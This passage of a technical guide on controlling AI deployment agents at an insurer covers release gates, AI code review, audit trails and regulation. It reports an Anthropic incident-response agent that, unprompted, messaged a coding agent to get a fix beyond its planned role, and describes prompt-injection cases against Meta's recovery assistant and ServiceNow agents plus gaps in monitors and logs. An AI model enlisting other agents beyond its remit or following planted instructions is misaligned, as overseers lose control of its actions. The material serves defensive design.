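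When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something in the conversation as consent. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Approving a release requires the same judgment about whether someone's consent covers a particular action. The gate avoids the problem by checking for an approved ticket with a matching version.

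Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. By default, the classifier's block rules include production deployments.

Some companies let AI reviewers approve code before it joins the main branch. Clinton describes how Anthropic controls this. The company sorts its code by risk, and some entire codebases require human approval. For other code, several AI reviewers, each with a narrow task, examine every proposed change. A new reviewer starts in shadow mode, a trial period in which it posts comments for people to approve, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it. Once the reviewer can approve changes itself, people check a sample of its approvals, drawn more heavily from riskier code.

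Clinton argues that separate reviewers don't share blind spots. This seems optimistic if they run on the same model, since a model that misunderstands a database command may misunderstand it whatever task it is given. The sampling matters because it can reveal mistakes that all the reviewers make.

Clinton reports that the share of changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The first figure counts comments, not bugs stopped before they reached customers. The second was estimated in hindsight from known bugs. Neither measures how often the AI reviewers approve harmful changes.

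Clinton also cites Intercom, a customer service software company whose *AI is approving our pull requests* gives the original figures. AI reviewers approve over 19% of the company's pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) with no human reviewer. Once approved and merged, code reaches production in 12 minutes on average, so approving the code is nearly the same as approving the release. Over nine months, the company doubled its deployments while downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35%.

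That drop covers the whole company, including the roughly 80% of changes that AI did not approve alone, and Intercom changed much else in the same period. Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. These figures group changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them. The best evidence about approval itself is a pilot of just over 100 changes that AI approved, none of which engineers had to revert. But the AI reviewer refuses large changes, so people review the harder ones.

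Other companies divide the work in a similar way. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, uses up to seven specialized AI reviewers that can approve clean code and block a merge if they find a serious problem. At Customer.io, a marketing software company, AI approvals took 33 minutes, compared with an earlier average of 3.5 hours, according to *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. Changes that the company's system flagged as high-risk and sent to people took about a day.

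AI reviewers also raise false alarms. Honeycomb, which sells software monitoring tools, describes one that reported a severe timing fault in some code. An engineer who knew the code saw that the fault couldn't occur. Without the engineer's review, the team might have added protections it didn't need.

For the claims portal, the insurer should use all three, but only Lindqvist should be able to approve a release. The fixed rule checks the ticket and the version. The AI reviewer reads the change and may block it or warn Lindqvist. If the AI reviewer performs well for several months, including on changes with deliberate faults, the insurer could let it approve small, easily reversible changes. The insurer should consult its auditors first, as Intercom did before it expanded automated approval.

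### Emergencies

The most common emergency is a bad release, and the insurer has already approved the remedy for it. In an example from Anthropic's playbook, 4f2c9e1 is the bad release. It goes live at 13:52 and stops the portal from storing each claim status for 60 seconds, so every page view now sends a request to an older system that can handle only 50 a second.

At 14:00 the playbook's monitoring script detects that 1.9% of claim status requests are failing, compared with the normal 0.2%. It starts an agent, which finds that a release went out minutes earlier and begins the rollback at 14:02. Version 8c41d07 is live again at 14:04, without anyone approving that particular rollback.

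The timing in the example is lucky because the script runs only once an hour. If the release had gone out at 14:01, the script might not have checked it until 15:00. The insurer should rely on the deployment agent's own check five minutes after each release and use the hourly script as a backup.

A rollback doesn't help if the previous version has the same fault. Suppose attackers are exploiting a security hole that has been in the portal for months, and the fix is a new version that nobody has approved. The agent should have no emergency mode that skips the gate, since an attacker or an overeager agent could then declare an emergency. The insurer can instead speed up approval by naming deputies for Lindqvist, keeping one on call at all hours and letting that person approve a short emergency ticket from a phone. The ticket would still name the exact version.

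If the gate, the ticket system or the agent is broken, somebody has to change the portal directly. Lindqvist keeps production rights for such cases. The insurer should keep that access separate from everyday logins, have it expire after an hour or two, and alert Joan Petrie and the security team whenever someone uses it. A person should have to unlock it with something neither the general assistant nor the deployment agent can imitate, such as a physical security key.

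On the next working day, someone other than Lindqvist should review what happened, because emergency access suspends separation of duties. The reviewer should also ask why the normal route was too slow. If engineers use emergency access every week, they are bypassing the release gate, and the insurer needs to fix the normal route.

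## How the separation fails: misled agents and chains of agents

Anyone who can influence the general assistant's requests can try to change the claims portal through the deployment agent. If the deployment agent carries out a request that no authorized person wanted, the portal changes even though the assistant has no production rights.

### The confused deputy

The name for this problem comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. The article describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output.

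The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare's engineers let it write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were there too. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

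The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own license for the system directory, and no way to indicate which one it meant to use for a particular file. The parts correspond closely to the insurer's arrangement:

| Tymshare | The insurer |
|---|---|
| The customer | The general assistant, acting for Adler or misled by a stranger's text |
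| The compiler | The deployment agent |
| The license to write in the system directory | The deployment agent's production rights |
| The file name that the customer supplied | The version and ticket number in the request |
| The billing file | The live claims portal |
| The operating system, which checked only the compiler's license | A production server that checks only the deployment agent's credential |

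The compiler did exactly what its code specified, so the customer could exploit it only through the file name. The insurer's position is worse because a deployment agent that runs on a language model may also respond to the wording of a request.

Making the compiler refuse certain file names would not have worked. Customers had good reasons to write to other directories, occasionally including this one, and somebody would have had to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare's rule for when a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". An insurer that gave its deployment agent a list of forbidden versions would have similar trouble, because the list would need a new entry whenever someone found a security hole in an old version. The release gate avoids this by allowing only one approved version.

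Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. Without a capability for the billing file, the customer could not have directed the compiler to write to it. The company Hardy worked for built an operating system on this principle, but an ordinary deployment server doesn't work this way. The insurer can get part of the benefit from Adler's signed token, which ties her right to request a deployment to a single version.

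### Meta's account recovery tool

In 2026 attackers used a deputy of this kind to take over Instagram accounts. Meta, Instagram's owner, had introduced an AI support assistant that could help locked-out users. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that attackers asked the assistant to change the email address on accounts they didn't own. The assistant sent a confirmation code and then a password reset link to the attackers' address. The targets included the Obama White House account and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

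Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the mechanism differently. It says the AI tool "functioned as intended", but a separate piece of code did not check that the address a person gave matched the one on the account. The reset link therefore went to whatever address the person gave. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, cites a filing in Maine to report that Meta had notified at least 20,225 people and that the takeovers began around April 17. Meta disabled the tool at the end of May.

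The reports also conflict on whether two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, protected anyone. The Decoder reported that the attackers bypassed it, while Meta wrote that they could log in only to accounts that did not have it turned on.

The Decoder treats the attack as a prompt injection. If Meta's explanation is right, nobody had to trick the model, because the code behind it would have accepted the wrong address from anyone. Meta has an interest in describing the problem as an ordinary bug. Either way, the tool could do something the requester could not, and no program outside the model checked whether the requester owned the account. A more cautious model might have refused some of the requests, but verifying the address before any reset, as Meta promised to do, is more dependable.

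### One agent enlisting another

The attackers in the Meta case dealt directly with the tool that had the rights, but where several agents work together, an attacker may never need to contact the powerful one. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AppOmni, a security company, found this weakness in the AI agents that ServiceNow sells for help desks and other office work. Text planted in a record could lead a harmless agent to enlist a more powerful one, which could then change records or send data out. By default, ServiceNow's software put agents in the same team and let them find each other.

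ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and made the risks clearer in its documentation. The AI Agent Index, a catalog of AI agents and their safety practices, classifies the finding as risk research rather than an incident.

By default, these agents run with the privileges of the employee who started the interaction, not those of whoever planted the text. If an administrator asks an agent to summarize a record, the record's author may be able to use the administrator's rights. The fix Meta promised would not help here, because the person making the request is a real employee who holds those rights.

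### Anthropic's incident-response agent

An agent can also exceed its planned role without being attacked, as Anthropic's incident-response agent did after a model change in November 2025.

The agent could read production logs, run an incident's Slack channel and draft a report afterward, but it could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. Anthropic moved it from the model Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions.

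Clinton describes an incident in which the agent found the root cause in a stack trace, the list of functions a program was running when it failed. The person it was waiting for had not arrived. In its reasoning, which Anthropic later read in the logs, the agent noted that it had done what it was asked, no human was there, and it could try fixing the problem itself. It had no tool for changing code, but another agent on the company's Slack did. For the first time, and unprompted, it messaged that agent and asked for a fix. The second agent submitted a code change, which a person reviewed before putting it into production.

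Anthropic's assessment of what the agent could write was still accurate, but a Slack message was enough to produce a code change.

In a second article, Clinton concludes that a company should base an agent's boundary on its access and actions, not on its instructions or anyone's belief about what the model can do. The older model had the same access to the coding agent but had never used it, so a limit based on the agent's past behavior would have become inaccurate on the day of the upgrade.

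Anthropic kept the new behavior, and its agents now regularly pass fixes to each other this way. Clinton considers the controls effective because people could see the exchange in a Slack channel and the code still needed human review. The evidence is better for the review than for the visibility. Clinton doesn't mention anyone stepping in while the agents were exchanging messages, and Anthropic worked out the reasons from the logs. The second agent does not seem to have been much of a check either, since it wrote the fix.

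According to Clinton, the worst possible outcome was a proposed code change that contained a line from a production log. That assumes the reviewer would have caught a bad fix, but someone reviewing code during an outage might miss it.

### Computing what an agent can bring about

A registry record like the insurer's would have listed three tools and no code changes for Anthropic's agent. Karp's (2026) distinction between permission and authority, made in an online discussion of security terms, explains why that record would have been incomplete. A caller that is allowed to call a service has permission to do so. If the service updates a database in response, the caller also has the authority to make that update. A tool list shows only an agent's permissions. To find everything the agent can bring about, a company has to trace the agent's messages through the other agents.

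The insurer can do this by drawing each agent as a point, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it may message. A label on each arrow lists the changes the sender can ask for. If the receiver accepts free text, the label is "anything", because the receiver might act on whatever it reads.

Suppose the insurer has four agents. The general assistant can open change tickets. An incident agent reads the portal's logs and writes reports. A coding agent proposes code changes, and the deployment agent releases versions and restores the previous one. The insurer permits three kinds of message:

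```
general assistant  -- anything -->  coding agent
general assistant  -- release  -->  deployment agent
incident agent     -- restore  -->  deployment agent
```

The reach of an agent a is then

reach(a) = own(a) ∪ (label(a,b) ∩ reach(b)) ∪ (label(a,c) ∩ reach(c)) ∪ …

with one bracket for every agent that a can message. The set own(a) contains the changes a can make with its own tools. The sign ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only what two sets share. Since b's reach may depend on further agents, the calculation runs in rounds. It begins by setting each agent's reach to its own changes, then applies the formula to all the agents, and repeats this until no set grows. It always finishes, because there are only so many changes to add.

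Suppose someone puts the general assistant, the incident agent and the coding agent into one chat channel so that engineers can follow an outage in one place. Joan Petrie, who owns the deployment agent, keeps it out of the channel. Each agent in the channel reads the others' messages and may act on them, which adds five free-text arrows to the drawing.

| Agent | Changes it makes itself | Through others, before the channel | Through others, with the channel |
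|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Open a ticket | Propose code; release | Propose code; release; write a report; restore |
| Incident agent | Write a report | Restore | Restore; open a ticket; propose code; release |
| Coding agent | Propose code | Nothing | Open a ticket; write a report; release; restore |
| Deployment agent | Release; restore | Nothing | Nothing |

Before the channel opens, the coding agent has no route to production. In the first round afterward, it gains the ticket and the report, which the other two agents can produce themselves. In the second round, it gains the release, which it can ask the general assistant to request, and the rollback, which it can get through the incident agent. Petrie's precaution makes no difference, because both of the deployment agent's permitted callers are in the channel.

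These results are upper limits because they assume that every agent along the way complies and that no check stops the request. A model may well refuse an odd request from another agent, but Anthropic's experience is a reason not to count on it. That concern doesn't apply to checks that a program or a person enforces, so the insurer should repeat the calculation with those included.

The release can then go ahead only if Karl Lindqvist, the release manager, approves it. The rollback can still go ahead without him, because it is approved in advance and the incident agent isn't requesting it on anyone's behalf. Any agent in the channel might therefore cause a working version of the portal to be taken out of service without a person agreeing to it.

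The insurer can fix this by letting only the monitoring script request an automatic rollback. None of the three agents could then trigger one, because the script contains no model and does not read the channel. The response would be slower for faults that the incident agent would recognize but the script would miss, since the agent would have to call an engineer.

A company with hundreds of agents could compute most of this from its registry, because the permitted callers field in each record lists the arrows that lead to that agent. The registry would miss chat channels and any other place where one agent can write and another can read. Such places matter even when nobody intended them for messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 test agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated through a shared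 store of software packages. At the insurer, agents could leave text for each other in tickets, the code repository and the wiki.

Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two diagrams, one showing who passed authority to whom and one showing where content can flow. The second should include people outside the company. If a visitor to the claims portal can get text into its error log, the diagram should have an arrow from that visitor to the incident agent. In the worst case, the visitor can use everything that agent can reach.

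The calculation also treats each change separately, so it can miss harmful combinations. Once the channel is open, the coding agent can propose a change and get the general assistant to open the ticket describing it. The coding agent could then influence both the code and the description that Lindqvist reads. Muruaga's gateway can forbid such pairs of actions, but its guarantee holds only if somebody has listed every dangerous combination.

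### What each defense stops

The insurer has four main defenses against a misled agent. It can accept only structured requests, recheck the requester, keep a list of permitted callers, and require independent approval. The table estimates whether each defense would have stopped each of the four cases. These estimates are judgments based on the published accounts, since nobody has tested the defenses on these cases.

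| Defense | Tymshare's compiler | Meta's recovery tool | ServiceNow's agents | Anthropic's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured requests | No; a file name is already structured | No; so is an email address | Partly; the attacker could still trigger a permitted request | Impractical; a coding agent needs free text |
| Check on the requester | Yes | Yes | No; the employee had the rights | Yes; no person had asked |
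| List of permitted callers | No; customers were supposed to use the compiler | No; so were Instagram users | Yes, if it left out the agent that read the planted text | Yes, if it left out the incident agent |
| Independent approval | Yes, if the approver recognized the file | Yes, if the account's owner had to agree | Yes, if the approver noticed the change | Already in place; a person reviewed the fix |

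Structured requests protect the deployment agent from persuasion. If it accepts only an application name, a version and a ticket number, an attacker cannot include an argument, and an ordinary program can check each value. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes this kind of check in a demonstration agent that Google built to handle returns. In the test attack, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000. A gateway outside the model enforces limits on transactions.

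A limit on the amount would not stop a $140 refund that the customer wasn't owed, and a request for the wrong version of the portal can still have a valid format. Google's design also has each agent sign its changes to the database. The signature identifies the agent and exposes later tampering, but it is still valid if the agent was misled.

A fresh check on the requester would have protected Meta's users. The insurer's check relies on Adler's token, but the assistant requests that token from the login server and supplies the version number. If a planted instruction in a wiki page misleads the assistant, the assistant can obtain a valid token in Adler's name for the wrong version, much as the planted text in AppOmni's research exploited an employee's privileges.

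The insurer can narrow this gap by having the login server show Adler the application and version, and issue the token only after she confirms them. She knows which version she asked for, so she can notice a different one. But this adds a prompt to each release, and on a busy day she might confirm it without reading.

A list of permitted callers blocks agents that have no reason to call the deployment agent. The AI Agent Index notes that ServiceNow lets an agent's owner define who may discover or invoke it. Such a list does not stop a permitted caller that someone has misled. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) describes how researchers got past a caller check at Google by misleading an agent that used a trusted account.

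The list also covers only the last step of a chain. In the chat channel, the general assistant, which is on the list, passes the coding agent's request to the deployment agent. The insurer should therefore have the assistant request a release only for a person who has just asked for it. The login server can enforce this by requiring Adler's confirmation for every token.

Independent approval can stop a bad request that has passed the other checks, as long as the requester doesn't control where the approval request is sent. According to The Decoder, Meta's assistant asked for confirmation but sent the code to an address the attacker had just supplied. The Decoder suggests sending it to the address already on file or to a device the owner has verified. Similarly, the insurer's ticket system should look up the release manager in the company's own records and ignore any name in the request. A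 chat message saying that Lindqvist has approved the release should not count as approval. Muruaga's design likewise treats all messages from other agents as data, never as authorization.

Requiring approval when a request is made does not protect actions that the insurer has approved in advance, such as the rollback, which is why the rollback needs such a short list of callers. A misled agent may also have influenced the evidence that Lindqvist reads, so the ticket should show whether Adler confirmed the request herself and which agents handled it before it reached Lindqvist.

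## What the audit trail must show

Suppose that in March an auditor picks version 4f2c9e1 from the list of the claims portal's releases. By then Ruth Adler has moved to another project, and the deployment agent runs on a newer model. The auditor asks five questions:

1. Who asked for the release, and through which assistant?
2. What gave that person the right to ask?
3. Which agent carried out the release, and with which model, instructions and tools?
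4. Who approved it, and what exactly did the approval cover?
5. What changed on the live portal?

The insurer can answer them if its systems recorded each step as it happened and used one request number throughout.

### Seven records for one release

The login server creates the number when Adler confirms her request and puts it in her token. The service that receives the request copies it onto the change ticket. The production server reads it from the ticket, because the release tool accepts only a version and a ticket number. Neither agent writes the number.

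This invented example shows the audit trail for request 5508, with version identifiers shortened. The right-hand column shows what the auditor could no longer establish if that row's record were missing.

| Record and the system that writes it | Entry | Open question if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Request (login server) | Ruth Adler confirmed a request, made through the general assistant, to release 4f2c9e1 under ticket CHG-2291 | Whether Adler asked, or the assistant entered her name by mistake |
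| Right (service that receives requests) | Adler belonged to the group that maintains the portal | Whether she was entitled to ask on that day |
| Agent (program that starts the agent) | Deployment agent, record version 1.4: model release of September 2026, instructions 12, tool list 5 | Which model and instructions were behind the agent's actions |
| Approval (ticket system) | Karl Lindqvist approved 4f2c9e1 as the replacement for 8c41d07 | Whether anyone agreed to this version |
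| Gate (production server) | The ticket was approved, unused and for the right version, so the server allowed the release | Whether the approval had any effect on the release |
| Change (production server) | The account "deploy-claims" replaced 8c41d07 with 4f2c9e1 | Whether 4f2c9e1 went live, and what it replaced |
| Check (program that compares error rates) | Errors stayed under the limit, so no rollback followed | Whether the portal worked afterward |

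*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes similar links, from the initiating request through the permission and policy to the tool call. It adds that auditors need the version of the policy and a record of any overrides, so the gate's entry should also identify the approval policy in force.

Without the record of Adler's right, the auditor could still look up the group that maintains the portal, but would find its members as of March. Adler has since left the group, so the request would look unauthorized even though Adler had the right to make it at the time.

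A missing approval is harder to interpret. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent sends emails that a person must approve first. If the approval log is complete for the period and contains no approval for an email, the email broke the policy. If part of the log is lost, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor reports the loss as a separate problem. The insurer must therefore be able to show that its ticket log is complete.

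The trail needs the gate's entry as well as the approval and the release, because a system can record a decision and then ignore it. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replayed public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. In each workflow a person approves or rejects a step, and the study ran it once with an approval and once with a rejection. Of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, 4 carried out the step after a rejection. Three of these never checked the person's answer, and the fourth followed its rejection branch but then wrote "Approved" in the record.

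The trail also needs an entry for the change itself, because an approved action may never run. Deng and colleagues also tested CrewAI, a framework for building agents, on tasks that paused for approval and then resumed. It saved every approval but never ran 336 of the 672 approved actions. The 672 actions came from repeated runs of 42 tasks chosen to probe this weakness, so the share is weak evidence of how often the failure happens in everyday use. If the deployment agent dropped an approved security fix this way, someone who read only the ticket could think the portal was safe.

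### Whose name the log shows

If the general assistant released software under Adler's login, the production log would show "ruth.adler" and the version. The entry would be the same if she had typed the command herself, or if the assistant had followed an instruction planted in a wiki page. Neither Adler nor the insurer could prove whether she had anything to do with a bad release.

A shared account causes the same problem in Zhao's case. The agent's log lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. No surviving record shows which of these happened.

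An account that only the deployment agent uses removes this doubt about who acted, but it does not identify who authorized the action. Borah makes this point about Claude Tag. In a shared channel, connected systems record Claude's actions under Claude's service account, no matter who requested them.

Anthropic's documentation states that there is ["no per-action log of every task and who asked"]. This contradicts Borah, who writes that Anthropic's own log ties each task to a requester, so that an investigator can match the two logs. An administrator can see who created a scheduled task. For other work, the investigator has to find the conversation. Code changes link back to the Slack thread where the work began, but an entry in another service's log may show only the account name and a time.

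When a task uses a member's personal connections, Anthropic records it under that member's name. The same channel can therefore produce some log entries that name Claude and others that name a colleague, even though Claude carried out both kinds of task. An insurer that used Claude Tag as its general assistant should keep personal connections away from the deployment agent.

### What Anthropic records, and where the gaps are

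According to Clinton, Anthropic sends every automated approval, tool call and message between agents to its SIEM, a system that collects security logs and raises alerts. Each entry includes the signals behind the decision. The security team treats agents as a new kind of insider threat and raises alerts when one behaves in ways it shouldn't.

Anthropic's customers have to assemble their trail from several places:

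| What the product records | Where the record goes | Gap in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's decision to allow or refuse each tool call | The customer's own log system, once someone turns on the export | It does not identify the permission rule or setting that refused a call |
| Refusals by a centrally managed hook, such as the release gate | The same log system | Builds from before mid-November 2026 record nothing when the hook refuses a direct tool call |
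| Claude Tag's network requests | An export on the administrator's activity page | A request can go through without an entry |
| Claude Tag's conversations and tool calls | Transcripts that the customer retrieves with a program | Only Enterprise customers can get them |
| Exchanges of an identity token for short-lived cloud credentials | The organization's activity log | Later requests that reuse the credential do not appear there |

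The missing refusals matter most for the insurer. Anthropic's sample settings for regulated companies require at least version 2.1.309 of Claude Code, which Anthropic acknowledges is one of the versions with the gap. A company that copied the sample would have a gate that blocks unapproved releases but leaves no trace of the attempts. The production server would have no record of them either, because a call that the hook refuses never reaches it. If a misled agent tried forty times in October to release an unapproved version, the insurer might never find out. The insurer should raise the minimum version and treat the absence of refusals in older logs as no evidence either way.

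By default, even a newer build of Claude Code logs a refused call to a tool on a company's own server as "mcp_tool", without the tool's real name. An administrator can turn on a setting that adds the server and tool names. According to Anthropic, the full arguments appear on the entry for a completed call, so the entry for a refused release may still not show which version the agent tried to release. The insurer can have the hook's script write a separate line with the version and ticket number to the company's log system.

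Anthropic advises customers to check the connected service's own log as well as Claude Tag's export of network requests, because the export is "best effort". The same advice applies to a deployment agent, since the production server's record is better evidence of a release than anything the agent's software exported.

### Keeping the records out of the agents' reach

An agent that can edit its own log can hide a mistake, and an attacker who controls the agent can hide their actions. The usual protection is a hash chain. Each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing or deleting an old entry invalidates every later fingerprint.

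Hash chains are good at exposing later tampering. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a chain that also requires a secret key. The system detected all 500 tampering attempts, which were of five kinds, including deleting an entry, swapping two entries and forging a fingerprint. But an attacker who had the key could have rebuilt the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that keeps authorization and logs off the agent's machine, recommends storing the latest fingerprint somewhere else, such as in storage that nobody can overwrite. If someone with enough access then rewrote the entire log, its new fingerprint wouldn't match the stored one.

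A hash chain cannot show an event that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log, explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem using aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's log and made its software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

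Records can also be incomplete without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three in one reply, the software rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified program.

Careful reading does not make up for this. Dai and colleagues gave 115 altered records to people and AI models, along with the originals. By majority vote, the human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals.

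A second, independent record worked far better. This ledger was kept outside the agent's software, at the points where the software called the model and acted on its surroundings. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, comparing the ledger and the agent's log in both directions caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

Zhao reaches the same conclusion by proof. In the model, an agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. Suppose that log shows only approved releases. The log would look the same if there had been one more release that nobody approved or logged. So no sound rule that reads only this log can confirm that every release had approval. Signing the log doesn't help, because both histories produce the same signed entries.

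In the insurer's trail, neither agent writes any of the seven records. The agents' own logs are worth keeping because they may explain why an agent acted, but the auditor shouldn't have to rely on them. The records' independence also depends on who administers the systems. If Joan Petrie's team runs both the deployment agent and the production server, one administrator could remove a release from both logs. Each system should therefore send a copy of every entry straight to a log store that the security team runs. Neither agent should have credentials for that store, and Petrie and Lindqvist should be able to read it but not change it.

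The settings that control whether records are sent need protection too. A file in a code repository can turn off Claude Code's log export unless central settings prevent it, and a coding assistant can propose changes to such a file.

A permanent log can conflict with the duty to delete personal data, because a request may quote a customer's claim. In the design *aiAuthZ* describes, each entry's fingerprint covers a digest of the content instead of the encrypted content. An administrator can later erase the content, and the chain still shows that the event occurred and what the system decided.

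### Signed and single-use authority

An auditor who accepts the approval for 4f2c9e1 is trusting the ticket system, whose administrators could insert an approval that Lindqvist never gave. A signed record would reduce that dependence. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe such a system for payments. Like Yu and colleagues' custodian protocol, it limits each authorization to one exact operation, identified by its fingerprint, and to a single use. Once Lindqvist had approved a release, the rest would go roughly like this:

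1. The system checks that everyone's authority is still current and issues a credential that expires within minutes.
2. The production server computes the fingerprint again from the instruction it has actually received, and makes the release only if the two fingerprints match.
3. The system adds a permanent entry showing how the credential ended, whether by use, expiry, cancellation or rejection.

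Refused and abandoned attempts would also leave entries in the audit trail. The design keeps every grant of authority as a permanent entry and records any change to it as a new entry. The auditor could then look up what Adler was allowed to request in December, even if the group's membership had changed by March.

Blackburn and colleagues report no test of the system. They describe its design and follow a few payments through an imaginary company. The five named authors are executives of ChainIT, which is behind the system. They acknowledge that it would not stop a deceived approver or two approvers who colluded. Anyone who took over the keys that issue credentials could also defeat it.

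Experimental evidence exists for the problem, but not for this solution. Deng and colleagues had a user approve a bank transfer, then withdraw it and approve a different one before the agent resumed. Agno, another agent framework, carried out the withdrawn transfer in all four cases tested with each of three models. It still held the old confirmation when it resumed, and acted on it before reading the new message. Checking current authority at the moment of execution, as in step 1, should prevent this.

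The insurer could adopt the most useful part without buying a new platform. The signed grant in Yu and colleagues' protocol would serve as the approval record, and the production server already checks and closes the ticket.

### What outside rules require

Financial reporting rules called for much of this before companies had AI agents. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of companies listed in the United States to assess every year whether their controls over financial reporting work. This applies to the claims portal if it feeds claim amounts into the accounts, because an unauthorized release could then change the reported figures.

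ISA 315, an international auditing standard, lists change controls among those an auditor may need to understand, including controls that separate the ability to write a change from the ability to move it into production. In the insurer's arrangement, Adler writes the code and only the deployment agent can release it. The auditor would still ask who can change the agent, because without limits on that access Petrie could give it a tool that skips the gate.

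As Zhao notes, ISA 315 also distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). A release log can satisfy either one without the other.

Insurers in the European Union must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Article 9 requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their systems in a controlled manner, with no exception for changes that an AI agent carries out.

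The EU's AI Act has its own logging rule, which covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rule to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products under Annex I.

An agent that only releases a claims portal probably isn't a high-risk system, but Annex III includes AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. If the insurer released such a pricing model through the deployment agent, the logging duty would apply to the model. The release trail would still help, because it would show which version of the model was live when a customer received a quote.

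Meeting Article 12 might not satisfy the auditor with the five questions. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical system logs, which record inputs, outputs and errors, are not enough where people and AI share the work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight, which these logs do not capture.

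Draft technical standards also leave gaps. A September 2026 draft from the IETF's WIMSE group lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. According to Zhao, these fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect. A record that met the minimum could show that the agent requested a release without showing which version.

### Routine checks

Before looking at any records, the insurer should write down the claim it wants to check. Zhao requires four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and their writers, and the rule for deciding. The claim might be that, for every release of the portal in November, someone other than the requester approved the exact version before the release began. One release without such an approval disproves the claim, so the insurer has to account for every release to confirm it.

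Auditors often sample because checking everything by hand costs too much, but a small sample easily misses rare problems. If 5% of releases lacked a valid approval, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them 28% of the time, since 0.95 to the power of 25 is about 0.28. The insurer would need a sample of 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A program can instead match every release to its ticket each night, and it should do so in both directions:

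- Each change in the production server's log needs an approved ticket, an authorized rollback or a session of emergency access.
- Each ticket that the server closed needs a change in the log, or an error that explains why there is none.

The program can't check whether Lindqvist had good reasons to approve a release, so a person from outside the platform team should read a small sample of complete trails. The sample should favor rollbacks, approvals that took only seconds, and releases that came soon after a refusal.

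The insurer should also test that a rejection blocks a release. All four faulty workflows that Deng and colleagues found contained an approval step, so a check of the source for that step passed them all. The insurer can request a release in staging, have Lindqvist reject it, and confirm that the staging version has not changed. It should repeat the test whenever anyone edits the gate or the ticket system.

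Every few months, Petrie should list the people who may request releases but never do, the permitted callers that have sent nothing, and the tools that the agent has not called. Petrie can remove most of these unused rights, but should keep the rollback tool even if the agent hasn't needed it for a year, because rehearsals in staging can show that it still works. Before removing anything, Petrie should check how complete the log is, because a right that looks unused in a best-effort export may be in use every day. The log of the system that grants the right is safer to rely on.

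## When a separate agent is worth having

Ordinary programs now make nearly every decision in the insurer's arrangement, from checking the ticket to triggering an automatic rollback. The deployment agent's model does little except turn down odd requests, so the insurer may not need a second agent.

The same parts can form two simpler designs. In one, the general assistant calls the deployment tools itself, and the release gate blocks unapproved releases. In the other, a fixed pipeline makes each release by running the same scripted steps every time. Any agent may start the pipeline but not alter it.

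Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of these designs with a registered deployment agent. The closest study is Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda's *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), which compares a pipeline with manual approvals to one where AI agents make some of the decisions. It describes its results as "anonymized/simulated", and the share of changes that fail drops from 8.5% to 5.9% in its table but from 9.8% to 6.1% in its text. The choice therefore has to rest mainly on how each design works.

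### How the designs differ

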